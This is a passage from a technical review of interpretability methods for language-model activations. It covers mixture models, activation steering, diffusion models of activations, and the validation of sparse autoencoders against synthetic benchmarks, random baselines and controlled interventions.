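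The additive picture could also explain why concepts spread over neighbouring regions. Shafran and colleagues found separate regions for happiness and surprise within a wider neighbourhood of emotions. If "emotion" is one factor and the particular feelings are others, regions that share the emotion factor would lie close together. However, a single curved concept cut into pieces would produce the same pattern. Comparing the centres of four regions, such as happy questions, happy statements, sad questions and sad statements, could help distinguish the two explanations. If the factors add, the step from question to statement should be the same vector for happy and sad text, so the four centres should form a parallelogram.

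### Confident responsibilities without clusters

In high dimensions, weak evidence from many coordinates adds up to near-certainty. For example, two equally common spherical Gaussians might have variance 1 in each of 2,304 coordinates and means that differ by 0.1 in every coordinate. For an activation drawn from one of them, each coordinate adds an average of 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats to the log-odds for the correct component. The average total is 11.5 nats, which corresponds to a responsibility of 0.99999. The log-odds vary between draws with a standard deviation of 4.8, so the correct component gets a responsibility above 0.9999 in about 68% of draws, and the wrong component gets the higher responsibility in 0.8%.

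This confidence is justified, because two components did produce the data. But two activations from the same component are typically 67.9 apart, compared with 68.1 for two from different components, so the components are hardly clusters in the everyday sense.

Responsibilities can be just as extreme when there are no clusters. Suppose the activations come from a single Gaussian with variance 10 along one direction and 1 along all others. If we fit two equally weighted spherical components with variance 1, the best centres are about 5 apart, on either side of the true mean. One of the two components then has a responsibility above 0.9999 for about 56% of activations, although the boundary between the components runs through the region where activations are densest.

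An MFA is less vulnerable because its loadings can account for the extra variance along ten directions in each region. But it still treats coordinates as independent evidence when they share correlations that the loadings miss. Responsibilities close to 0 or 1 are therefore not evidence of natural clusters. A partition can still be useful without natural boundaries, and a better way to test it is to refit the model on new data and check whether the same activations stay together.

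We also cannot rely on the data to determine the number of clusters. *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in Bayesian Model-based Clustering* (Chandra, Canale and Dunson, 2020) studies Bayesian mixtures with standard priors as the number of dimensions grows and the number of data points stays fixed. In this limit, the posterior puts all the points in one cluster if each cluster has its own full covariance, and puts each point in its own cluster if all clusters share one covariance. Both results hold whatever the true clusters are. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) proves a similar result for mixtures over binary variables.

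These theorems do not apply directly to the MFAs of Shafran and colleagues, who had far more activations than dimensions and fixed the number of components in advance. But the largest MFAs have few activations per component relative to the number of dimensions, so it would be unwise to treat the number of components as a count of the model's concepts. As a remedy, Chandra and colleagues propose mapping all the data to a few shared latents and fitting the mixture there. This suits data whose clusters differ along a few common directions, but activations with thousands of overlapping factors may not have such a small shared space.

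### Why steering towards an untypical centre works

The density of a Gaussian is highest at its centre, but in high dimensions almost no draws land near it. *SCOPED* (2025) describes how nearly all the probability of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions lies in a thin shell of radius √d. With 2,304 dimensions, the radius is 48, and the distance of a draw from the centre varies by only about 0.7. Draws miss the centre because the region around it has so little volume, even though the density there is e¹¹⁵² times that of a typical draw. Real activations vary more along some directions than others, which makes the shell thicker.

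This complicates the use of MFA's exact likelihood to detect unfamiliar activations. A test that flags only low densities would accept a point at the centre of a region, even though no typical activation resembles it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) instead proposes flagging inputs whose density is too far above or below the value expected for typical data.

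Yet steering towards the centres of regions works fairly well. One likely reason is that a centre is unusual only in having so many coordinates close to average at once. Its projection onto any single direction is the region's average in that direction, which is an ordinary value, and later layers take such projections of the residual stream as input.

Normalisation probably helps too. *Angular Steering* (2025) points out that the normalisation before each attention layer and multilayer perceptron rescales the activation to a standard length. Suppose the centre of a region has length 4 and a typical activation in the region has an additional perpendicular offset of length 3. The activation then has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1 its component along the centre is 0.8, compared with 1 for the centre itself. Moving to the centre therefore removes the details of the particular context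 and strengthens what the region's activations have in common. However, the residual stream itself is not rescaled, so a shorter activation also gives more relative weight to whatever later layers add.

The direction of the move also matters, because the log-odds between two Gaussians with the same spherical covariance change fastest along the line joining their means. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses this argument to explain why adding a difference of means can steer a model. In the example with 2,304 coordinates, the centres are 4.8 apart. Moving an activation 2.4 towards the other centre raises that component's average log-odds from −11.5 to 0, although the move is only 5% of the shell's radius.

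Adding the difference between two centres would keep the activation's offset from its centre, so a typical member of one region would become a typical member of the other. Moving 40% of the way to a centre instead shrinks the offset from that centre by 40%, so an activation that started on the target's shell would end up well inside it. Shafran and colleagues found that differences of means steered worse than MFA centres in most settings, contrary to what this geometry suggests. Their comparison is inconclusive, because the two methods had different target concepts and the difference vectors came from only 72 positive and 72 neutral examples each. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) sets out a more controlled comparison of six edits to separate the effects of changing an activation's angle, preserving its length and adjusting the edit for each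 token.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) shows that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. This alone is little cause for concern, because there are only countably many prompts, so almost every point in activation space is unreachable from any prompt. The practical question is whether later layers process the edited activation much as they would a natural one.

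### Infinite likelihoods and bad starting points

If every component has its own covariance, the likelihood has no upper bound. One component can centre on a single activation and shrink while the others cover the rest of the data. In 2,304 dimensions, each halving of its width adds about 1,600 nats to that activation's log-likelihood. The MFAs of Shafran and colleagues prevent this by sharing one noise covariance across all components. No component can become narrower than the shared noise, and reducing that noise would make the other activations fit badly.

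Local optima are harder to avoid. In *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) proved that bad local optima exist even with unlimited data from equally common, well-separated spherical Gaussians. Their example has two true centres close together and a third far away. A bad solution puts one fitted centre between the close pair and the other two on the distant one. No small change improves this solution, and its log-likelihood can be arbitrarily worse than that of the best solution.

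Poor solutions of this kind are common in practice. Jin and colleagues proved that when expectation-maximisation starts from randomly chosen data points, the probability of reaching a good solution falls exponentially with the number of components. Random starting points often miss some of the clusters. With ten equally common clusters and ten random starting points, the chance of getting one in each cluster is 0.04%. With 1,000 of each, about 37% of the clusters get no starting point.

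Using more components than clusters helps, because with three starting points per cluster only about 5% of clusters get none, and one can remove redundant components afterwards. But the result still depends on where training starts. Shafran and colleagues found that the average distance between fitted centres was 144 when training started from random activations and 108 when it started from K-means. A description of activations can be useful without being the global optimum, but a boundary that appears in only one run may reflect the starting point more than the language model.

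### Curved and continuous factors

Some factors vary smoothly along a curve, which a mixture has to cut into pieces. In Mistral 7B, for example, the representations of days and months form rings. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies curved representations in a counting task.

A mixture can cover a single curve with few components. For example, 12 components can cover a circle of radius 1, each with one loading along its piece of the circle, so that no point on the circle is more than 0.034 from the nearest component's line. With centres alone, the error would be as large as 0.26. But the number of components multiplies when several such factors vary independently. Four circles at once need 12⁴ = 20,736 components, nearly two-thirds of the number in the largest MFA. A sparse dictionary with 12 latents per circle would need only 48 latents.

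The cuts also make a factor harder to follow. The signs and rotations of the loadings are independent between neighbouring components, so a local coordinate that increases with the factor in one region may decrease with it in the next. Tracing the whole curve would require aligning the regions' coordinates afterwards.

SAEs have much the same problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that SAEs cover concepts such as years with many overlapping latents, each of which responds to a limited range. Only the whole group shows the shape of the concept. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), an SAE with an L1 penalty could use dozens of latents on a single circle before its loss stopped improving. This could waste much of a dictionary, because dividing a common curved factor more finely may reduce the loss more than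 learning a rare factor would.

In other cases, a continuous factor is easy to read with a linear map, and dividing it into regions or latents would only complicate it. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models long sequences of letters from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. The best predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. With three hidden states, these probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle.

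At the best layer, a linear probe on the residual stream explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the probabilities, depending on the language model and the process. When the probabilities were shuffled, it explained very little. Writing the appropriate probabilities into the probe's subspace left the model's predictions about as good as before, while writing unrelated ones made them much worse. The models therefore appear to use a continuous quantity, which a mixture would have to divide into regions with separate centres.

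### The case for mixtures

The best evidence for real clusters comes from the final layers of networks. In neural collapse, first observed in image classifiers, the last-layer activations for each class gather tightly around the class mean. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) defines the class of a language model's activation as the next token. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured neural collapse in hundreds of language models and found that it increases with model size and training. It also correlates with how well a model generalises, even among models of the same size.

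A mixture is a natural description of activations that have collapsed in this way. But the clusters correspond to the next token, so they mainly show what the model is about to output and do not separate the factors that led to the prediction. The evidence also concerns the last layer, whereas Shafran and colleagues fitted their MFAs to earlier ones.

A different argument comes from random matrix theory. Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures*, studied network activations for images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that turns Gaussian noise into pictures. The argument has three steps:

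1. Each layer of the generator and of the network under study limits how much a small change in its input can change its output. Functions of Gaussian noise with this property concentrate tightly around their averages.
2. Consider the matrix of dot products between activations from several classes. As the numbers of activations and dimensions grow together, its leading behaviour is the same as if each class were a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.
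3. Many standard methods, including spectral clustering and support vector machines, use the data only through these dot products. For them, the Gaussian mixture is an adequate substitute for the real distribution.

Seddik and colleagues confirmed this on generated images with several networks, and found the same behaviour on real ImageNet photographs. However, a Gaussian mixture that matches the data's dot-product behaviour may still differ from the data in other ways. In particular, a description that keeps only means and covariances discards the non-Gaussian structure that makes factor directions identifiable.

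*The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) shows that replacing data with a Gaussian mixture can fail even for classification. In its model, each data point is a weighted sum of independent factors, a few of which depend on the class. The replacement leaves a classifier's accuracy unchanged in the high-dimensional limit if these class-dependent factors are Gaussian within each class. Otherwise, the accuracy generally depends on their exact distribution.

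A projection onto a typical direction adds up many small contributions, which makes it nearly Gaussian. A projection aligned with one strongly non-Gaussian factor does not average out this way. Interpretability researchers are looking for such directions, since a factor that is usually absent is far from Gaussian. The theorem assumes at most as many factors as dimensions, so it does not cover superposition, but there is no obvious reason superposition would remove the problem.

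### A diffusion model of activations

One can avoid choosing between regions and directions by learning the distribution of activations with a flexible network. In February 2026, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, did this for the middle layers of two Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They used a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, and trained it on a billion activations. The procedure is simple:

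1. Rescale each activation x so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw Gaussian noise ε and a time t between 0 and 1, and mix them with the activation: x_t = (1 − t)x + tε.
3. Train a network to predict ε − x from x_t and t, using squared error.
4. To generate a new activation, start from pure noise at t = 1 and follow the predicted direction back to t = 0 in small steps.

The diffusion models have between 0.5 and 3.4 billion parameters, so some are larger than the 1-billion-parameter model whose activations they model. The table shows the largest diffusion model for each Llama model. The Fréchet distance compares the distribution of generated or reconstructed activations with that of real ones. "Added loss" is the increase in Llama's prediction loss when reconstructions replace its activations. The last two rows show how well one unit can detect a labelled concept, averaged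 over 113 tasks (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Measure | SAE | Diffusion model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, 1B | 1.99 | 0.53 | 0.22 for two real samples |
| Fréchet distance, 8B | 6.91 | 5.93 | 2.60 for two real samples |
| Added loss, 8B | 0.198 | 0.051 | 0 for the original activations |
| Concept detection, 1B | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.79 for Llama's own neurons |
| Concept detection, 8B | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.82 for Llama's own neurons |

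The Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances, so a single Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training data would score about as well as a second sample of real activations. A low distance therefore does not show that the model has learned any structure beyond a Gaussian. The diffusion model for the 8B network has not yet matched even the means and covariances. Luo and colleagues also compared generated and real activations along the top two principal components. The generated activations looked almost the same as the real ones, but so did SAE reconstructions.

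The added loss is better evidence, since it depends on how Llama responds to the activations, but the comparison with the SAE is uneven. Luo and colleagues reconstructed each activation by mixing it with an equal amount of noise and having the diffusion model remove the noise. The noisy version of a 4,096-dimensional activation can still contain up to 2,048 bits of information about the original, and the diffusion model does not have to encode any of it as a short list of latents.

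Luo and colleagues ran a more practical test using steering. They steered Llama in the usual way, added noise to the edited activation, and then used the diffusion model to remove the noise. This moves the activation back towards the learned distribution while keeping much of the intended change. Across 500 SAE directions, the method improved the trade-off between expressing the concept and writing fluently. It also helped with steering vectors for three personality traits in the instruction-tuned model, although the diffusion model was trained only on the base model. The benefit was largest for strong edits, which suggests that moving activations away from their natural distribution does degrade the output.

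Performance also improved with compute, more predictably than it does for most methods of analysing activations. Each 60-fold increase in compute halved the gap between the training loss and its estimated floor of 0.52, and steering and concept detection improved as the loss fell.

The drawback of a diffusion model is that it has no explicit factors. An MFA returns a region, a responsibility and a few local coordinates, and an SAE returns a list of latents with a direction for each. The nearest equivalent in a diffusion model is the noise vector from which it generates an activation. The coordinates of this vector are independent Gaussians, so the rotation problem would remain even if the model fit the distribution of activations perfectly.

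Luo and colleagues instead looked for concepts in the diffusion network's internal neurons. One neuron detected baseball almost perfectly, and the examples that activated it most strongly were all about baseball. But they needed labelled data to find this neuron. It is also a nonlinear function of the activation, with no atom that one could add to steer the model. Many of the diffusion network's other neurons remain uninterpreted, so part of the original problem is still unsolved, now in a second network.

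*UniSteer* (2026) restores one way to select a concept. It trains a similar model that also receives a text description, so a user can request activations that match the description. The description plays the role of a component's label, but someone has to supply it, whereas an MFA or an SAE can find candidate concepts that nobody thought to look for.

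## Testing whether the recovered factors are real

A fitted model returns latents even if the activations do not contain the factors it assumes. Tests of those latents range from measuring reconstruction error, which is easy but gives weak evidence, to editing the network and comparing the effect with a control. The true factors are known only in artificial data, so researchers can use such data to find out what errors a method makes and which scores fail to detect them.

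### Good reconstruction without the factors

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 factors with random directions. On average, 20 factors were active at a time. To match the data, they gave every autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents.

When all factors were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the factors. Only 3 of the 3,200 factors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK atom. Top-K recovered 99.9% of the factors. When the factors' frequencies ranged from about 6% of activations to about three per million, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but Top-K recovered 43% of the factors and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

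Wrong atoms can reconstruct well because there are so many to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, and so accounts for about 12% of its squared length. Twenty well-chosen atoms can account for most of the squared length, even if none is a true factor.

The test is unusually hard because the data have only about as many dimensions as recovery requires. By the rough formula k ln(m/k) from the discussion of identifiability, 20 active factors out of 3,200 need about 100 dimensions, and the data have no more than that. The same formula gives about 980 dimensions for the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304. But Top-K succeeded, so the first dataset did contain enough information to find the directions.

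### Artificial activations with realistic structure

The factors in that experiment were independent of one another. The standard version of *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 factors in 768 dimensions, adds several kinds of dependence. It builds each activation in five steps:

1. Draw a Gaussian number for every factor. The numbers share 25 random components, so some of them are correlated.
2. Switch a factor on if its number exceeds a threshold, which sets how often the factor occurs. The intended frequencies range from 40% down to 0.05%.
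3. Give each active factor a random strength, with an average between 4 and 5.
4. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the factors, which form 128 trees. A factor can be on only if its parent is, two siblings can't be on together, and a stronger parent makes its child stronger.
5. Add up the directions of the active factors, weighted by strength, and add a constant.

The shared components in the first step make some factors occur together. If two factors each occur 10% of the time and their Gaussian numbers have a correlation of 0.5, both occur in 3.2% of activations, compared with 1% if they were independent. The factors' directions overlap because they are random and packed into a small space. The average cosine similarity between a factor and its nearest neighbour is 0.15. The benchmark's creators estimate that a billion factors would produce the same average in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

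The creators recommend training autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, since real models probably have more factors than any autoencoder has latents. At that width, the best F1 score for detecting factors was about 0.88, from Matryoshka autoencoders. Supervised linear probes reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders missed. Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but recovered the factors poorly. When the creators packed the factors into fewer dimensions, making their directions overlap more, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse, so it was using the overlap to fit activations with the wrong latents. Matching pursuit did much better in the tests by Vafaii and colleagues, which allowed one latent per factor.

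Rankings also depend on how the autoencoders are trained. Using their own training settings on this benchmark, Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders recovered factors worst of the four types they tried, so neither set of results reliably shows which architecture is best.

In the benchmark's data, every factor is a straight direction, there is no noise, and the directions of "poodle" and "golden retriever" would be no more alike than those of two unrelated factors. Its creators describe the benchmark as a lower bound because a method that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a language model. This reasoning holds only if real activations are at least as difficult, and nobody knows what number of factors or amount of correlation and overlap would be realistic. The data also contain no text to describe and no network to intervene on.

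### Shrinking and vanishing factors

Some errors follow directly from the geometry. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study an SAE with no bias or sparsity penalty, whose encoder rows are the dictionary atoms. They prove that the true directions are an optimal dictionary when the overlapping factors point in opposite directions or form regular polygons, but the codes can still be wrong.

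Suppose three factors have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two mostly cancel, leaving the activation (0.5, 0.2). The encoder's raw values are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2, and the ReLU sets the last to zero. The third factor is therefore lost, and the second, which was the strongest, has a smaller latent value than the first.

In another example, three directions lie 120 degrees apart and the strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

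Cui and colleagues call these errors feature shrinking and feature vanishing. A better encoder would correct only some of them. In the first example, adding equal amounts to the second and third factors leaves the activation unchanged, so no method could recover the original strengths. The SAE's output is the sparsest exact code. In the second example, equal amounts of all three factors cancel, so the original strengths are again unrecoverable. But sparse coding could find the code (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reproduces the activation exactly, whereas the SAE misses the second factor.

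Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers the factors exactly in the limit of extreme sparsity, where factors almost never occur together. For less sparse data, they propose a reconstruction loss that gives less weight to coordinates that mix more factors.

### Absorption and hedging

Other errors affect the atoms as well as the codes. In Dorrell's "golden retriever" example, the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one, an error researchers call absorption. The general latent then looks correct on most inputs but misses particular subtypes.

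Hedging happens when a dictionary has too few latents for factors that tend to occur together. Suppose that factors A and B have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), that both are on in 8% of activations, and that each is on alone in 2%. The dictionary has one latent, which is on exactly when A is. The atom with the lowest squared error is the average activation with A on minus the average with A off:

(1, 0.80 − 0.02) = (1, 0.78).

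The latent detects A perfectly, but its atom is 38 degrees from A's direction. An edit that uses this atom would change B almost as much as A.

Widening the dictionary helps reduce hedging, because correlated factors can have separate latents. But it also allows the more specific latents that cause absorption. Both hedging and absorption can lower reconstruction error. In *SynthSAEBench*, stronger correlations between factors improved reconstruction while slightly lowering F1.

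### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, where the true factors are unknown, one can check whether a score distinguishes a trained autoencoder from one that has had little chance to learn factors. Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder** has random atoms that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen Encoder** has random encoder directions, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
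- **Soft-Frozen Decoder** lets each atom move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction is at least 0.8.

The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each autoencoder has 73,728 latents, 160 of them active. The Frozen Decoder's atoms are random draws with the same covariance as real activations.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | One-latent probing | Five-latent probing | RAVEL |
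|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

They also used GPT-4o-mini to write and test descriptions of 200 latents from each autoencoder. Accuracy was 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen one. Even with a Frozen Encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

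No single baseline comes close to the trained autoencoders on every measure, although Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match them. They cite scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL, but the 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder and the 0.73 from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Across three layers in two models, the trained autoencoder scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons of variance explained and in 41 of 60 comparisons of probing and RAVEL.

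The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also far from random. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any factor, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.95, the RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681. With fixed, uniformly random atoms, it was 0.562. The small movements therefore seem to account for much of the decoder's performance.

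The other RAVEL results are hard to interpret. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, trained autoencoders scored 0.51–0.53 and the baselines 0.48–0.52. RAVEL averages its cause and isolation scores, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The baselines could therefore have come close to the trained autoencoders simply because the trained autoencoders barely worked on this test.

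A dictionary of random atoms can reach a one-latent probing accuracy of 0.69, so that score alone is not evidence that a dictionary has found concepts. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and judging each measure by the gap between the design and the baselines.

### Descriptions of latents in random networks

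Researchers can also randomise the network instead of the autoencoder, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with GPT-2. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained Top-K autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents per autoencoder and then judged which marked tokens fitted each description. In many settings, especially with the larger models, latents from trained and random networks scored about the same. Scores dropped to near chance only when every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding.

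A random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent for that word, and "fires on this word" describes it accurately. A high description score can therefore reflect the input text alone. For this reason, Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random networks. It is therefore a better sign than the description score that a network has learned something.

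Scores based on descriptions can also understate a latent. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that these scores mix the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the latent. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, may have found a case of this. Some pairs of latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B seemed to track the topic of the current text, such as casinos in one text and healthcare in another. Steering with these latents moved the output towards the expected topic. A language model compared the steering results with examples and classified 2–5% as unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. No fixed description would fit such a latent, even though it affects the output.

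### An audit of the benchmarks

Most comparisons of SAEs on language models use SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of its measures. As part of the audit, Chanin applied them to two damaged versions of a public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. The first had its atoms shuffled among the latents, and the second had random weights but the same number of active latents.

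| Measure | Original | Shuffled atoms | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, small set of tasks | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, large set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the atoms didn't change the probing or description results, because these tests depend only on when a latent is active. They can't show that its atom points in the right direction. The random autoencoder scored lower on every measure, which shows that SAEBench can detect a complete failure to learn. However, the random autoencoder's probing accuracy of about 0.74 is still high enough to mislead anyone who takes 0.5 as the baseline.

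Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark he co-created, and compared their scores with how well they had recovered the true factors. Probing scores matched recovery fairly well, but they clustered near the maximum. With 16 latents, accuracy on single factors was above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The other two measures he could test this way did badly. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on data where two attributes, such as profession and gender, always coincide, then removes the latents most associated with the unwanted one. At the standard setting of ten latents, an oracle with the true directions and exact codes ranked below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 latents, the correlation between score and recovery was −0.64. A possible reason is that the oracle keeps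 each factor in a single latent, so most of the latents the test removes are unrelated to the unwanted attribute. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing latents affects only the intended concept. Its scores had almost no correlation with recovery at the standard setting, and with more latents they fell as training went on.

Chanin recommends against using either measure. Some of the evidence for whitening and for the variational sparse autoencoder came from these two measures, so that evidence is now weaker.

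Small differences on the better measures can be noise. Repeated evaluations of the same autoencoder with new random seeds showed that two single scores should differ by at least 0.004 on RAVEL and 0.008 on five-latent probing before the difference is treated as real. BeFOND's lead meets this threshold on RAVEL but not on five-latent probing. Retraining adds more variation. Among four similar Matryoshka designs, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

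### Interventions with a control

Editing a latent can provide evidence that the network uses it, but almost any edit changes the output somewhat. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) compared chosen latents with random ones. They looked for latents in Gemma 3 1B and 4B that predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. After excluding those that mainly tracked the prompt format, the answer's letter or the topic, they chose 55 and edited each one separately.

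The test measured the change in the margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. At the final token of the prompt, editing the chosen latents changed the margin by an average of 0.154 in either direction, less than the 0.237 for random latents active in the same setting. At the tokens of the question and answer options, the chosen latents had more effect than the random ones, at 0.187 compared with 0.146. In about 41,000 edits at those tokens, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 did the reverse. The latents influence which answers the model favours, but they are not a mechanism that can be switched off to correct its errors.

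The controls weren't closely matched on frequency or edit size. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for edit size, a clear difference remained only at the answer options.

A control can also show whether a kind of latent comes from the activations or from training the autoencoder. Sun and colleagues studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, which some researchers had suspected were training artefacts. They trained a new autoencoder on activations from which they had removed the subspace spanned by these latents, and it learned almost no frequently active latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser latents did not have this effect. The activations must therefore contain something that produces frequently active latents, although this test alone doesn't show that the network uses it.

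*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) combines interventions with a test of stability across seeds. It examines, in vision models, whether the effect of removing a latent carries over to its match in a second autoencoder. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed. None of 4,608 randomly rearranged pairs did, so a pass is unlikely to be luck. Even close matches often failed, so finding a similar latent in two runs does not guarantee that removing it has the same effect in both.

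### Judging a claimed factor

Suppose someone claims that one latent in a dictionary of 65,536 represents tax law. The latent is active on about one token in a thousand, and the examples that activate it most strongly all concern taxes. Four more tests would show how much of the claim to believe.

**Planting known factors.** A researcher can draw 50 random directions, using the covariance of real activations so that the directions overlap with natural factors. They then add each direction to a random 0.1% of the training activations, at about the strength of the tax latent, and retrain the autoencoder. If the autoencoder recovers 45 of the 50, it can find factors this rare and this strong. If it recovers five, it probably misses most such factors, so the absence of a latent for some other concept is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent that concept. Planting some factors in correlated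 pairs also measures hedging, and planting others as parent and child measures absorption. This step tests the method but can't confirm that the tax latent is real.

To test a claimed tax latent, we can compare it with the best tax latent from each of three random baselines: a Frozen Decoder autoencoder, a Frozen Encoder autoencoder and an autoencoder trained on a network with random weights. We use the same labelled texts for every search, but we must score the selected latents on new texts because the search itself inflates the score. For example, if 65,536 unrelated latents each split 200 balanced examples in half, the best of them would agree with the labels about 65% of the time by chance. If the claimed latent scores 0.90 on new texts and the best baseline scores 0.88, the 0.90 is poor evidence that training found a tax factor.

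**Held-out combinations.** One test is to select the latent using English texts about tax and both English and French texts about other subjects, then check whether it is active on French texts about tax. A latent for "English financial prose" would pass the selection but fail the test. It also helps to check subtypes of tax and subjects that often accompany it. If the latent is active on 95% of tax texts but only 20% of those about VAT, absorption is likely. If it is active on contracts that never mention tax, it may represent legal language in general. These checks may miss hedging, which can distort the latent's atom while leaving its activity correct.

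**An intervention with matched controls** can test whether a tax latent specifically affects tax predictions. The experimenter first decides which predictions should change, such as the probabilities of tax terms, and which should not, such as those of other legal terms. They then remove the latent's contribution on texts where it is active, and do the same for 50 other latents that are active on the same texts with similar frequency, scaling each edit to change the activation by the same distance. If the tax latent were no different from the controls, it would have a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) of having the largest effect on tax terms. A large effect on the other legal terms would suggest hedging.

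A latent that passes the first three tests and fails the fourth is still useful for finding texts about tax. It may be a property that the network represents but doesn't use for these predictions, or the activation may contain a second copy of the information elsewhere. Removing everything a supervised probe can detect about tax would help distinguish these explanations. If the predictions then change, the network uses information about tax, but this latent holds too little of it to matter on its own.
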